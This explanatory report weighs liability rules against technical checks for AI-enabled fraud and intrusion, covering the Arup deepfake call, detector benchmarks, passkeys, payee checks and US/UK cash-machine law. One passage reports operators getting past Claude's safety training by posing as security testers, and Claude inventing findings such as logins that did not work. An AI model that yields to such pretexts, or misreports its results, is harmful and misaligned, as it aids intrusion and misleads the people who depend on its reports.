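# Liability, insurance and legal rules versus technical fixes for AI-enabled intrusion and impersonation

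## AI-enabled intrusion, impersonation and who bears the loss

AI-enabled intrusion is unauthorised entry into computer systems or accounts in which artificial intelligence does part of the attacker's work. AI-enabled impersonation is the use of AI to pass for someone the victim trusts, often with a deepfake, which is AI-made audio, image or video that imitates a real person. Both crimes are older than AI, but AI reduces the skill and labour they require. Legislators, courts and insurers can change the rules on who pays for the loss, which gives whoever must pay a reason to prevent it. Engineers can build checks that detect or block the attack. People disagree about which approach will prevent more harm, and about whether either can do much without the other.

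### Two incidents and a count

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, inviting the employee to a group video call about confidential transactions. According to RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, everyone else on the call was a deepfake, and the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five local bank accounts. The police came to believe that no real conversation had taken place. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, explains that the fraudsters made a recording from public video and audio of the officer, played it, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. Arup's statement, printed in Construction Briefing's *Arup employee falls victim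 to US$25 million deepfake video call scam*, reported no breach of its internal systems. Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, used the phrase "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025). Out of curiosity, he had tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software, which took about 45 minutes and was not very convincing.

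In the other incident, in mid-September 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators got round Claude's safety training by posing as security staff running a defensive test. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login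 details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though this judgement concerns a 2025 model.

The usual source for the scale of such crime is the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), through which the American public reports online crime to the FBI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records just over a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, 26 per cent more than in 2024. Victims lost $8.6 billion to fake investments and $3 billion to business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as an executive or a supplier to obtain a transfer. Arup's loss would fall into the second category. The report labels 22,364 complaints as "AI related", with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of total losses.

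The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if the information in it refers to AI. The count therefore misses victims who never suspected that a voice was cloned, but it may include victims of a bogus fund that promised profits from AI trading, even if the deception involved no AI. The FBI stresses the undercount. It compares the $632 million of investment losses with a reported AI link to the roughly $8 billion of investment losses overall, and infers that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap alone cannot establish it, since some of those frauds presumably used no AI. The FBI did not record the label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to examine.

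The count is close to useless for intrusions. Sixteen complaints about ransomware (software that locks a victim's system until the victim pays) mentioned AI, and their recorded losses come to $0. The FBI's figure for all ransomware, $32 million, normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and outside repair work, and some organisations report no loss at all. Espionage of the kind Anthropic described would hardly show up in the loss figures, since a company whose designs are stolen has no obvious sum to report. The impersonation figures are fragile because one large case can change them so much. Losses from AI-related business email compromise came to $30 million across 135 complaints, so one more fraud the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled the total.

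### Break-ins, unauthorised payments and authorised ones

Who bears the loss depends a good deal on which of three things happened. The first is a break-in, meaning entry into a system or account without permission. Even when no one makes a payment, a break-in can do harm through copied records, a halted factory or weeks of repair. The system's owner usually bears this loss first, then tries to recover some of it from an insurer, a software supplier or a contractor.

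An unauthorised payment is one that the account holder did not make or approve, for example when a thief uses a stolen login to send money. In Britain and the United States, legislation generally requires the payment provider (a bank or other firm that sends or receives payments for customers) to refund a consumer for such a payment.

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster deceives the account holder into making the payment. The loss has traditionally stayed with the customer because the bank followed the customer's instructions, but in 2024 Britain began requiring payment providers to refund many such victims. Arup's transfers were of this kind because its own employee gave the instructions.

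Whether a payment counts as authorised can depend on who makes it. Suppose a caller with a synthetic voice claims to be from the bank's fraud team. The payment is unauthorised if the customer reads out a passcode and the caller then moves the money, but authorised if the customer moves the money to a "safe account" on the caller's advice. A different party may therefore bear the loss, even if the deception and the sum are the same.

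Crime statistics do not separate authorised from unauthorised payments. The FBI definition of business email compromise covers both hacked email accounts and plain persuasion, and describes the outcome as "unauthorized transfer of funds". Payment law, however, would normally treat a transfer made by a deceived employee as authorised. Nobody can therefore work out from the IC3 tables how much of the $20.9 billion fell under each rule.

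### The least-cost avoider

Ideally the thief would pay. When no court can reach him, or he has already spent the money, someone else has to bear the loss. Economists' argument about who that should be goes back to Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he proposed that accident law should, justice aside, minimise the sum of accident losses, prevention costs and the cost of administering the system. The natural candidate to bear a loss is then the least-cost avoider. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) defines this as the party who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost.

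Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, sets out the simplest case, in which only one party can take care. Let *x* be that party's spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm. Society does best when *x + p(x)h* is smallest. If the party must pay for the harm, this sum is also its own expected cost, so it chooses the *x* that is best for society.

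If a bank's customers lose £10 million a year to fraud, and a control costing £4 million a year would prevent £6 million of it, the control is worth having. It reduces the total annual cost from £10 million to £8 million, made up of £4 million for the control and £4 million in remaining fraud. But if customers bear the losses, the bank would spend £4 million and save nothing, so it has no financial reason to buy the control. If the bank bears the losses, the control saves it a net £2 million a year, so it buys it.

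This assumes that customers cannot tell a safe bank from an unsafe one. Shavell points out that customers with perfect knowledge of a product's risks would pay less for a risky one, which would push the firm towards safety even without liability. For this to work in banking, customers would need to know each bank's fraud record and move their accounts accordingly, which seems unlikely for a loss that most people do not expect to suffer.

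The example also does not settle what form the liability should take. Under strict liability the bank refunds every loss, while under a negligence rule it refunds a loss only if it took too little care. Here the bank buys the control under both rules, but the remaining £4 million falls on the bank under strict liability and on the customers under negligence. A negligence rule is also harder for courts to apply, because they have to know what the control costs and what it achieves, whereas under strict liability they need only observe the loss. And a bank that has met the required standard of care gains little by going further. Shavell gives research and development as an example of conduct that is hard to write into a negligence standard. This is a weakness where attackers change their methods quickly, because the control a court would have required last year may not be the one that matters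 now.

Administrative costs can cancel out the gain. Shavell reports estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. At that rate, refunding the remaining £4 million would cost a further £4 million, twice what the control saved. Those estimates concern lawsuits, and a bank that pays refunds by a standard procedure should spend far less. They are still a reason to prefer a simple refund rule to litigating each case.

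### When two parties can each prevent part of the loss

More than one party can usually prevent a fraud. Suppose customers can help by phoning the supposed payee on a number they already have before they send money to a new account. Say this costs them £1 million a year in time and trouble and prevents £3 million of fraud that the bank's control would miss. The best outcome is now for both the bank and the customers to act, at a total cost of £6 million.

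| Who bears the loss | Bank buys the control | Customers phone first | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, always | No | Yes | £1m + £7m fraud = £8m |
| Bank, always | Yes | No | £4m + £4m fraud = £8m |
| Bank, unless the customer failed to phone | Yes | Yes | £4m + £1m + £1m fraud = £6m |

If one side bears the whole loss, the other has no reason to help prevent it. Similarly, Shavell's general result is that victims who receive full compensation have no incentive to take care. The usual legal remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing. If the standard of care is set correctly, both sides then take proper care. Setting that standard is difficult because deepfakes make some once-reasonable precautions, such as listening for a familiar voice, nearly worthless. A rule that still required them would put losses on people who could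 not have avoided them.

A different problem arises when either of two parties could prevent the same loss and only one of them needs to act. In the Arup case, the bank that sent the money might have held the transfers, or the banks that ran the five receiving accounts might have frozen them. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that putting liability on the least-cost avoider can fail in such settings if neither party knows the other's costs, because neither can then predict whom a court will blame. A party that takes care bears the whole cost but lowers the expected liability of both. Each therefore has a reason to leave precautions to the other, and together they take too little care. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this a "tragedy of common safety". They prefer regulation that fines a party for lacking the precaution, whether or not an accident follows, so that each party answers for its own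 conduct.

They acknowledge that they describe an ideal regulator and leave aside problems such as capture by industry. Their typical parties are also strangers who have no time to talk, like two drivers about to collide. Banks deal with one another every day and can agree on who checks what, so the problem should be milder between them. It is likely to be worse between a bank and a firm it doesn't regularly deal with, such as the website that carried the fraudster's advertisement.

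### Moral hazard and displacement

In the table, customers who are certain of a refund no longer phone first. This is an example of moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will pay. The theory does not establish how large the effect is in practice, since fraud victims also lose time and suffer distress that no refund covers. Moral hazard also applies to firms, through insurance. In Shavell's account, an insurer that can observe a client's precautions bases the premium on them, so the client has a reason to be careful even with full cover. An insurer that cannot observe them will tend to sell only partial cover, so that the client still bears part of any loss.

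Displacement is the movement of fraud from a protected channel to a less protected one. It can make a security purchase wasteful without the buyer noticing. In the earlier example, a liable bank pays £4 million to prevent £6 million of fraud. If £5 million of that fraud reappears at a rival bank, the liable bank is still £2 million better off, but society has spent £4 million to eliminate £1 million of fraud. A fall in losses at the firms a rule covers is therefore weak evidence that the rule worked, unless someone has also checked the firms it does not cover. Cryptocurrency is an obvious place to check for displacement. Complaints that mention it account for $659 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses that the FBI recorded, and a refund duty on banks would cover at most the transfer the victim used to buy the coins.

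### Three positions

Those who think liability should come first can point out that it requires little knowledge from the government. Officials don't have to decide whether voice analysis works better than delaying large payments, because the firm that will bear the loss has a strong reason to find out and to adapt when attackers change their methods. But this argument holds only if the liable party can prevent some of the losses. If it can't, liability only shifts the loss, and Shavell himself concludes that ordinary insurance compensates victims far more cheaply than a liability system does.

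The case for putting technical fixes before liability rules is strongest for intrusions. A foreign intelligence service does not care who reimburses its victims, and no payment restores a stolen secret. In payment fraud, too, refunding Arup would have left the thieves with the same $25 million. If a login or payment system can be built so that a deceived person has nothing useful to give away, there is no loss to allocate. But detection tools make errors, and, as the bank example shows, an effective control that is worth its price can go unused because the party able to install it does not bear the loss.

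The remaining view is that liability reduces losses by making firms buy technology, and does little good otherwise. This view is the easiest to test. If it is right, then after a liability shift (a change in the rule for who bears a given loss), the newly liable party should spend more on controls, and total losses should then fall, including those in neighbouring channels. The view would be weakened if banks responded by paying the refunds and raising their fees, contesting more claims, or closing the accounts of customers who seemed likely to fall for a fraud.

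## What technical checks can and cannot stop

If liability works by making firms buy technology, its effect depends heavily on what they can buy. The obvious product is a deepfake detector, software that estimates whether a machine made a voice or a picture. The best detectors are now very accurate in tests. In October 2026 two voice detectors each made only three mistakes in 4,524 clips on an English-language leaderboard. But they may be less accurate on bank calls, which don't have studio sound quality, and because nearly all of those calls are genuine, even a small error rate can produce a large number of false alarms. Several other checks avoid both problems because they don't depend on recognising the fake.

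### How detectors learn

All current voice detectors share a basic design, according to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026), a survey by a professor of speech processing at Edinburgh. One component turns the sound into numerical features, and a classifier uses these to sort recordings into real and fake. Developers train the classifier on labelled examples of both. Many begin with a large model that has already learned the structure of speech from unlabelled recordings. Video detectors work in much the same way, either scoring single frames or looking for odd changes between frames.

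A classifier trained to separate genuine examples from fake ones will use any difference between them, even one unrelated to fakery. In two widely used voice datasets, the genuine recordings had longer silences at the beginning and end than the synthetic ones. A detector could score well by measuring silence, and an attacker could then defeat it by adding silence to the fakes. The better cues are mostly small flaws that a generator leaves in the waveform, and a new generator leaves different flaws. King describes detectors that had been trained on a generator but failed on it after someone changed a detail as small as its random seed. He thinks developers can probably make detectors robust to such changes. A substantially new generator is harder to defend against, though building one takes considerable expertise and perhaps a few thousand dollars of computing.

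Compression also makes fakes harder to detect. Phone networks and video services save bandwidth by discarding detail that people will not miss, which often includes the generator's traces. According to *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), heavy compression with H.264, a common video format, destroys the fine residue that many detectors rely on. *SynthForensics* (2026) measured the effect on 15 video detectors using AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip; guessing gives 50 per cent. Heavy compression cut the average AUC from 68.4 to 45.4 per cent on one test set, but by only 8 points on another.

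Voice detectors are usually judged by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real recordings wrongly flagged. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) tested AASIST, a leading detector when it appeared in 2022. Its equal error rate was 1.73 per cent on familiar material, 23.7 per cent on unfamiliar fakes and 46.7 per cent when those fakes also passed through a telephone network, which is close to guessing. A simpler detector, based on four measurements of vocal resonance, stayed at or below 25 per cent under compression, but its stability is of little use to a bank because its error rate was almost 20 per cent to begin with.

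*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that newer compression methods, which use neural networks to rebuild the sound, harm deepfake detection more than MP3 and similar formats do. King expects that ordinary internet calls may come to use these methods, in which case genuine speech will carry some of the same traces as synthetic speech. Detectors would then wrongly flag some honest callers. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) compressed real and fake speech separately and found that two of the neural methods, at low bitrates, mainly made detectors worse at recognising real speech.

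More training data helps, but *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz, 2025) argues that it cannot keep up with the number of possible conditions. Ten devices, ten compression methods and ten languages make 1,000 combinations, and one more compression method adds another 100. An attacker needs only one combination that the developer did not cover. The paper regroups earlier test results, which paired more than 160 sets of fakes with nine sets of genuine speech. Errors were fairly low for older generators but rose sharply for those released in 2024, especially when the genuine speech came from meetings, interviews or social media. The paper concludes that a detector should not be the main check on a financial transaction. But its data covered research detectors, and commercial ones have since improved a lot.

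### The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni et al., 2025) tested 15 voice detectors on 14 datasets. With one threshold for all the data, the best commercial system had an equal error rate of 3.0 per cent and the best open-source system 15.7 per cent. The commercial system's rate rose to about 10 or 12 per cent on the hardest datasets. Simulated room echo increased the errors of three open-source systems by half. By July 2026, *Teffic-Audio* (2026) had lowered the best result on the benchmark's leaderboard to 1.454 per cent.

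The three-mistake result comes from a different leaderboard, Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, keeps the correct answers secret so that vendors cannot tune their products to them. Half of the clips are real and half come from about 25 speech generators. In *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), who work for Neural Defend, report that the company's two models reached 99.93 per cent accuracy in the October 2026 release. The number of systems with at least 95 per cent accuracy rose from two in May to 13 of 28 in October.

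The detectors below the top scorer varied widely. One commercial product flagged as fake 53.7 per cent of the real speech it accepted for analysis, and another missed 30.5 per cent of the fakes. Nine of the 11 systems with downloadable weights did little better than guessing, or worse. A system that barely works could therefore satisfy a law or an insurance policy that required only "a deepfake detector".

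Scores would probably also be lower in a call centre. The genuine clips are of people reading aloud, which Berisha and colleagues found the easiest kind of speech, and they come from public collections that developers may have used in training. Podonos has prepared telephone-quality versions of the same clips, but Selvarajan and colleagues had no published results on those versions to report.

Video detection is much further behind. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) built *DF26*, a benchmark of 271 real clips of people speaking in public and 2,420 synthetic ones from seven recent video generators. They used it to test nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The best had an AUC of 69.7 per cent and an equal error rate of 35.9 per cent. One detector's AUC was 94.3 per cent on another recent benchmark but 49.8 per cent on DF26.

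Old training data explains much of this failure. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one new generator, then tested it on videos from generators it had not trained on. Its AUC rose from 66.5 to 96.8 per cent for Grok Imagine and from 76.6 to 95.6 per cent for Google's Veo, but hardly changed for Kling. Retraining on a different generator instead slightly lowered the detector's average score. A bank could reasonably hope to keep a detector current by retraining it, but could not know in advance which new fakes the detector would still miss.

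These were silent five-second clips, whereas a fraudster may use live video. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes a method for detecting unnatural eye movement during a two-person call. The method reached 82.5 per cent accuracy on the paper's own dataset. That dataset did not properly represent people whose eyes do not align or whose gaze is unusual for other reasons, and the system could mistake them for fakes.

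### How well people do

Instead of installing a detector, people can rely on their own judgement to tell real voices from fake ones. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest listening study so far, in which 1,768 people playing an online game made 35,532 judgements on clips from 138 voice systems. They recognised 71.2 per cent of the fakes, about the same as in a 2021 study with older generators, but accepted only 64.1 per cent of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7 per cent in the earlier study. A detector that judged the same clips was right 94.5 per cent of the time. Listeners' accuracy rose slightly with practice, from 67 per cent in the first five rounds to 71 per cent after fifteen.

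Players in such a game know that about half the clips may be fake, while an employee who answers the phone is thinking about the request. Employees are therefore probably worse than players at spotting fakes, although the game was made harder by showing the most difficult fakes more often. The drop in accuracy on genuine speech also matters for banks, because an employee who doubted more than a third of real customers could not do the job.

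With video, participants in Shykula and colleagues' study correctly identified 52.6 per cent of the new synthetic clips and 76 per cent of the real ones. They called clips from one generator fake about as often as they called real clips fake, so they apparently could not tell them apart. Automated detectors did comparatively well on that generator's clips. People also get little warning of their mistakes. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly identified 72 per cent of deepfake videos and 79 per cent of real ones, and were equally confident about both.

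### Ten million calls

Suppose a bank receives 10 million calls, and 1,000 of them use a cloned voice. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the genuine calls, rates similar to those of several good commercial systems on the Podonos leaderboard. The bank gets 950 true alarms and 199,980 false ones, so only about one alarm in 210 is right. If staff spent 15 minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take about 50,000 hours.

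More generally, let *π* be the share of calls that are fake, *t* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine calls that it flags. The share of alarms that are right is then

*πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)*.

When *π* is only one in 10,000, *f* matters far more than *t*. Catching every fake would add just 50 true alarms, while reducing *f* from 2 to 0.1 per cent would remove about 190,000 false ones. The Podonos winner achieved 0.1 per cent on studio speech. If that rate held on the telephone, one alarm in 11 would be correct, which a bank might accept.

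Longer calls give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2026) reports that one detector flagged 1.7 per cent of the seconds in 40 genuine meeting excerpts. If a single flagged second were enough to raise an alarm, the share of genuine calls flagged could be far higher than 1.7 per cent.

One remedy is to require a second sign of fraud. Suppose the bank raises an alarm only if the detector flags the voice as synthetic and the caller also wants to pay someone new straight after changing a contact number. If that pattern occurs in 90 per cent of the fraudulent calls and 1 per cent of the genuine ones, independently of the detector's errors, 855 true alarms and about 2,000 false ones remain. Another remedy is to screen fewer calls. Suppose the bank screens only calls that involve a large payment to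 a new payee, and that there are 50,000 of these, including 800 of the 1,000 fakes. The original detector then gives 760 true alarms and 984 false ones.

| What the bank does | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Fakes not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens every call | 950 | 199,980 | 0.5% | 50 |
| Screens every call, also requires a second sign | 855 | about 2,000 | 30% | 145 |
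| Screens only large payments to new payees | 760 | 984 | 44% | 240 |

Both remedies give staff a manageable workload but miss more fakes. The result for requiring a second sign also depends heavily on the two signs being independent. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), an ensemble of image detectors raised false alarms 9.4 times as often as one of its components did alone. With fakes at 1 per cent of images, 12.8 per cent of the ensemble's alarms were correct, compared with 56.5 per cent of the single detector's. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues warn in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (2026) that models trained on the same history tend to miss the same new fraud, and they suggest having a person review cases where models disagree. It is probably better to pair a voice detector with a payment record than with another voice detector.

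Software can also look for signs of a scam in what is said instead of signs of a fake voice, which helps against human swindlers as well. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tested this on 76 harmless conversations that began like scams, and its system wrongly flagged five. The test was deliberately difficult, but a false-alarm rate of 6.6 per cent is still too high for automatic blocking across a whole bank. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) recommends that a scam alert during a phone call lead to a review instead of cutting the call off. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that more false alarms can be acceptable when an alarm triggers a call-back before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

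### Logins with nothing to give away

Phishing-resistant authentication ties a login to the real site, so a deceived user has no code to pass on. When a customer registers, her phone or a small hardware key creates a private cryptographic key and a linked public one, and sends the public one to the bank. At each login, the bank sends a random number. The device uses the private key to sign both that number and the address of the site the browser is visiting. The device has no matching key for a lookalike site, and the real bank would reject a signature made for the wrong address. Passkeys, which many banks and email services now offer, work this way.

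Google reported in 2019, after a year-long study with two American universities, that codes sent by text message stopped 96 per cent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 per cent of targeted ones. None of the users who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. A perfect voice clone does not change this result, because the customer never sees the secret stored on her security key and so cannot read it out.

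But an attacker can use malicious software to steal a session after the login, or persuade a help desk to register a new device. Some intrusions need no login because they exploit a flaw in the software, and AI tools that find and repair such flaws are better suited to stopping those. The method also does not stop an authorised push payment (APP) scam, because the real customer logs in. If thieves switch from stolen logins to persuasion, the switch could look like a success in the bank's own accounts.

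### Calling back, checking the name and waiting

In a call-back, the employee or customer hangs up and rings the supposed executive, supplier or bank on a number from her own records, never one from the message, which takes the conversation out of the attacker's control. This takes a few minutes and works equally well against crude and flawless fakes. It would very likely have exposed the Arup fraud. There are few good measurements of how well call-backs work, because firms rarely record a fraud that a phone call prevented. The check fails if a criminal has already changed the stored number or taken over the phone line. It also fails if nobody makes the call, and fraudsters try to prevent it by insisting on secrecy and haste.

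A payee-name check compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account. Before the payer confirms, the sending bank passes the name and account details to the receiving bank, which replies that the names match, nearly match or do not match. The payer then decides whether to continue. Britain's largest banks introduced this check, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. Payment providers in the euro area have had to offer Verification of Payee since October 2025.

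The check is best at stopping invoice fraud, in which a criminal impersonates a real supplier but gives his own account number. SurePay, the company behind the Dutch version, has claimed that the check cut the fraud it targets by about 80 per cent. In Britain, however, APP losses rose from £421 million in 2020 to £583 million in 2021, the first full year of the check at the large banks, according to UK Finance, the banking trade body. The rise suggests that fraudsters found ways round the check, but it does not show that the check failed, since the pandemic moved much of life online and losses might otherwise have risen further. Fraudsters can give the victim the true name of the holder of a mule account (one used to receive and move on stolen money), with a story to explain it. They can also coach the victim to ignore the warning, or use a bank or country without the check.

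Payment delays give people time to think. Jagtiani and colleagues argue that speed is now a greater weakness than inaccurate detection, because some executive impersonations lead to a transfer within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact. Recovery is uncertain. In an industry survey they cite, only 22 per cent of organisations recovered at least three quarters of their stolen funds in 2024, down from 41 per cent in 2023. They propose using AI to spot doubtful payments early and slow them down. British rules have allowed such delays since October 2024, giving payment providers up to 72 more hours to investigate a payment they have reasonable grounds to suspect.

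Their evidence for delaying payments is weaker than their argument for it. They point to Britain, where APP losses fell by 2 per cent in 2024, to just over £450 million, and the number of cases fell by 20 per cent. But banks were improving detection, monitoring and intervention at the same time, so the totals don't show how much delay contributed. The figures also imply that the average loss per case rose by more than a fifth. A delay does little for a victim who still believes the story three days later, as people in romance and investment scams often do, and it can cause an honest customer to lose a house purchase.

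### Signed records and the European marking duty

Media provenance helps honest people prove that a recording is genuine. Under the C2PA standard, which several camera and software makers support, a device or program attaches a record of how it made or edited a file. It then signs the record together with a digital fingerprint of the content. Anyone can check the signature, and if someone later changes the content, it no longer matches the fingerprint. The signature proves who signed the record, but not that the scene was real. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign a picture the camera had not taken.

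Provenance checks are limited mainly because most genuine media still carries no provenance record, so a missing record is not suspicious. Ordinary phone calls also have no signed history that the listener can inspect. Romero-Moreno observes in *The enforced technical mandate* that criminals often strip the record from a file. There is no good evidence yet that provenance records reduce payment fraud. They seem better suited to news pictures and court evidence.

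The European Union has made a version of this approach compulsory for generators. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. A provider might use signed metadata or a watermark, a pattern hidden in the sound or image. Under the same article, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

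These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The May 2026 political agreement on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable mark. The same reform postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, which Romero-Moreno criticises for leaving a one-year gap.

Fraudsters can avoid marking their fakes by running an open-source generator on their own computers and deleting the step that adds the mark, or by using a service outside Europe's practical reach. The duty to disclose hardly deters someone who is already risking prison for fraud. King describes marking as something that a "good actor" does. It may still catch careless criminals, and the easiest tools are worth covering because people in Müller and Choong's game recognised only 61.3 per cent of fakes from commercial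 voice services, the lowest rate for any type. But someone has to check for the mark, and Article 50 does not require banks or phone companies to do so. Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, similarly complains that the Act lacks rules on identity verification.

### Who pays for each fix

Running a detector costs almost nothing. Biometric Update's *Aurigin AI shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark* gives one vendor's figure of under $0.001 per hour of audio. At that price, a bank could scan 10 million six-minute calls for less than $1,000. The larger burden is the 50,000 hours of review and the inconvenience to nearly 200,000 genuine callers. A bank has little reason to accept that burden while its customers bear APP losses.

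Phishing-resistant logins fit existing incentives better. The bank pays to install them and to help customers who lose their devices, but where the law makes it refund unauthorised payments, it also keeps the savings. A company that calls its suppliers back likewise spends its own staff time to protect its own money, so it needs no new liability rule to make this worthwhile, though an employee under pressure may weigh the matter differently. Payment delays take a little time from many honest payers so that a few victims keep large sums.

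Makers of cameras and AI generators pay for provenance and marking, which mainly benefit strangers who might otherwise be deceived or impersonated. The economic case for a duty like Article 50, even if criminals evade it, is that a generator company earns little from protecting these people.

Payee-name checks create a similar problem between banks, because the receiving bank must build a system to answer queries, but the customers it protects mostly belong to other banks. A bank that joins early also gains little until the others do. Britain's payments regulator ordered the largest banking groups to introduce the check, and later extended the order to about 400 more firms. The EU wrote its own version into law and barred payment providers from charging payers for it.

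## Cash machine disputes in the United States and Britain

In the 1980s the United States and Britain ran similar cash machines under nearly opposite rules. When a customer denied making a withdrawal, American law required the bank to prove that she had authorised it. British banks usually refused to pay, claiming that their systems could not be wrong. In *Liability and Computer Security* (1994), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson reported that British banks had nevertheless bought more of one important device than American banks, the opposite of what we would expect if liability makes firms buy technology.

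### Judd v. Citibank

In *Judd v. Citibank* (1980), Dorothy Judd denied making two withdrawals totaling $800 from her Citibank account in February and March 1980. She testified that she had never told anyone her personal identification number (PIN) or written it down, and a letter from her employer placed her at work both times. Citibank relied on computer printouts, which a branch manager with no expertise in computers explained to the court. He said that not even bank staff could retrieve a customer's PIN from the system, so whoever withdrew the money must have had Judd's card and known her PIN. But he admitted that the machines sometimes malfunctioned. Judge John Marmarellis described the problem as "who (or what) to believe, the person or the machine", and he believed Judd.

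Anderson calls this a landmark case and reports that the judge rejected Citibank's claim of infallibility because it placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on the customer. The opinion is narrower than that, since Marmarellis only declined to hold that a credible witness always faces such a burden when a machine's records contradict her. His decision also does not bind other courts, because he sat in a city trial court.

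The American rule predates the November 1980 judgment in Judd's case, although Anderson (1993), in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, writes that the Federal Reserve passed its regulations following this precedent. Congress enacted the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in November 1978. Its liability limits took effect in February 1979, and the Federal Reserve began issuing Regulation E, the detailed rules under the Act, that year. The confusion is understandable, because Judge Marmarellis himself seems to have overlooked the Act. He cited the 1977 proposals of a national commission on electronic payments and wrote that he looked forward to legislation.

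### The American rule

In disputes over a consumer's liability for an unauthorised transfer, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act puts the burden of proof on the bank, which has to show that the customer authorised the payment. This is easier than proving that she is lying, which is how Anderson describes the test. Regulation E gives the bank ten business days to investigate, or generally up to 45 days if it provisionally refunds her.

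If a customer's card is stolen, her share of the loss depends on how soon she reports it. She owes at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 if she takes longer. If she fails to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it, she bears all later losses that a timely report would have prevented, with no upper limit.

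Suppose a thief takes $300 on the day he steals a card and $400 four business days later, and the customer notices the theft at once. If she reports it the next day, she loses $50. If she waits until the fifth day, she loses $50 of the first withdrawal and all of the second, a total of $450. If the card never left her possession, the lower tiers do not apply, as Wolters Kluwer's *Consumer's Liability for Unauthorized Transfers* explains, so she owes nothing if she reports within the 60 days.

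A customer's carelessness does not change these limits. According to the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, even a customer who writes her PIN on the card keeps the same protection. A bank also cannot use its contract to impose greater liability, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. The 1977 commission had proposed a harsher rule, under which a customer who wrote her PIN on the card could have borne the loss. The rule Congress chose still gives the customer a reason to report a theft quickly, which is the one precaution only she can take. It also spares courts most arguments about how careful she should have been.

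*Ognibene v. Citibank* (1981), an early case under the Act, involved an impersonation. A man at a cash machine pretended to be on the telephone to the bank's customer service. He watched a customer enter his PIN, borrowed the customer's card, supposedly to test the next machine, and withdrew $400. Judge Mara Thorpe held that the withdrawals were unauthorised because the customer had lent his card but not given away his PIN. She noted that Citibank already knew of the trick and could tighten its security, which is close to the economists' argument for placing a loss on the least-cost avoider. The bank had put up a small sign telling customers not to lend their cards, but she found it inadequate because it did not explain the danger. Citibank could not charge the customer even the usual $50, because it had not shown that it had told him about the liability rules. If the thief had persuaded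 him to withdraw the cash himself and hand it over, Regulation E would probably not have helped him.

### Phantom withdrawals in Britain

British customers complained of "phantom withdrawals", debits for cash they had not taken out. Anderson, who advised many of these customers and their lawyers, reports that banks told customers they were lying, mistaken, or the victims of a friend or relative. The banks pointed out that most disputed withdrawals took place near the customer's home or work, whereas a computer fault would have scattered them around the country. They took this as proof that the customer had been careless. But a dishonest clerk at the local branch would also have used nearby machines, so the pattern was equally consistent with theft by bank staff.

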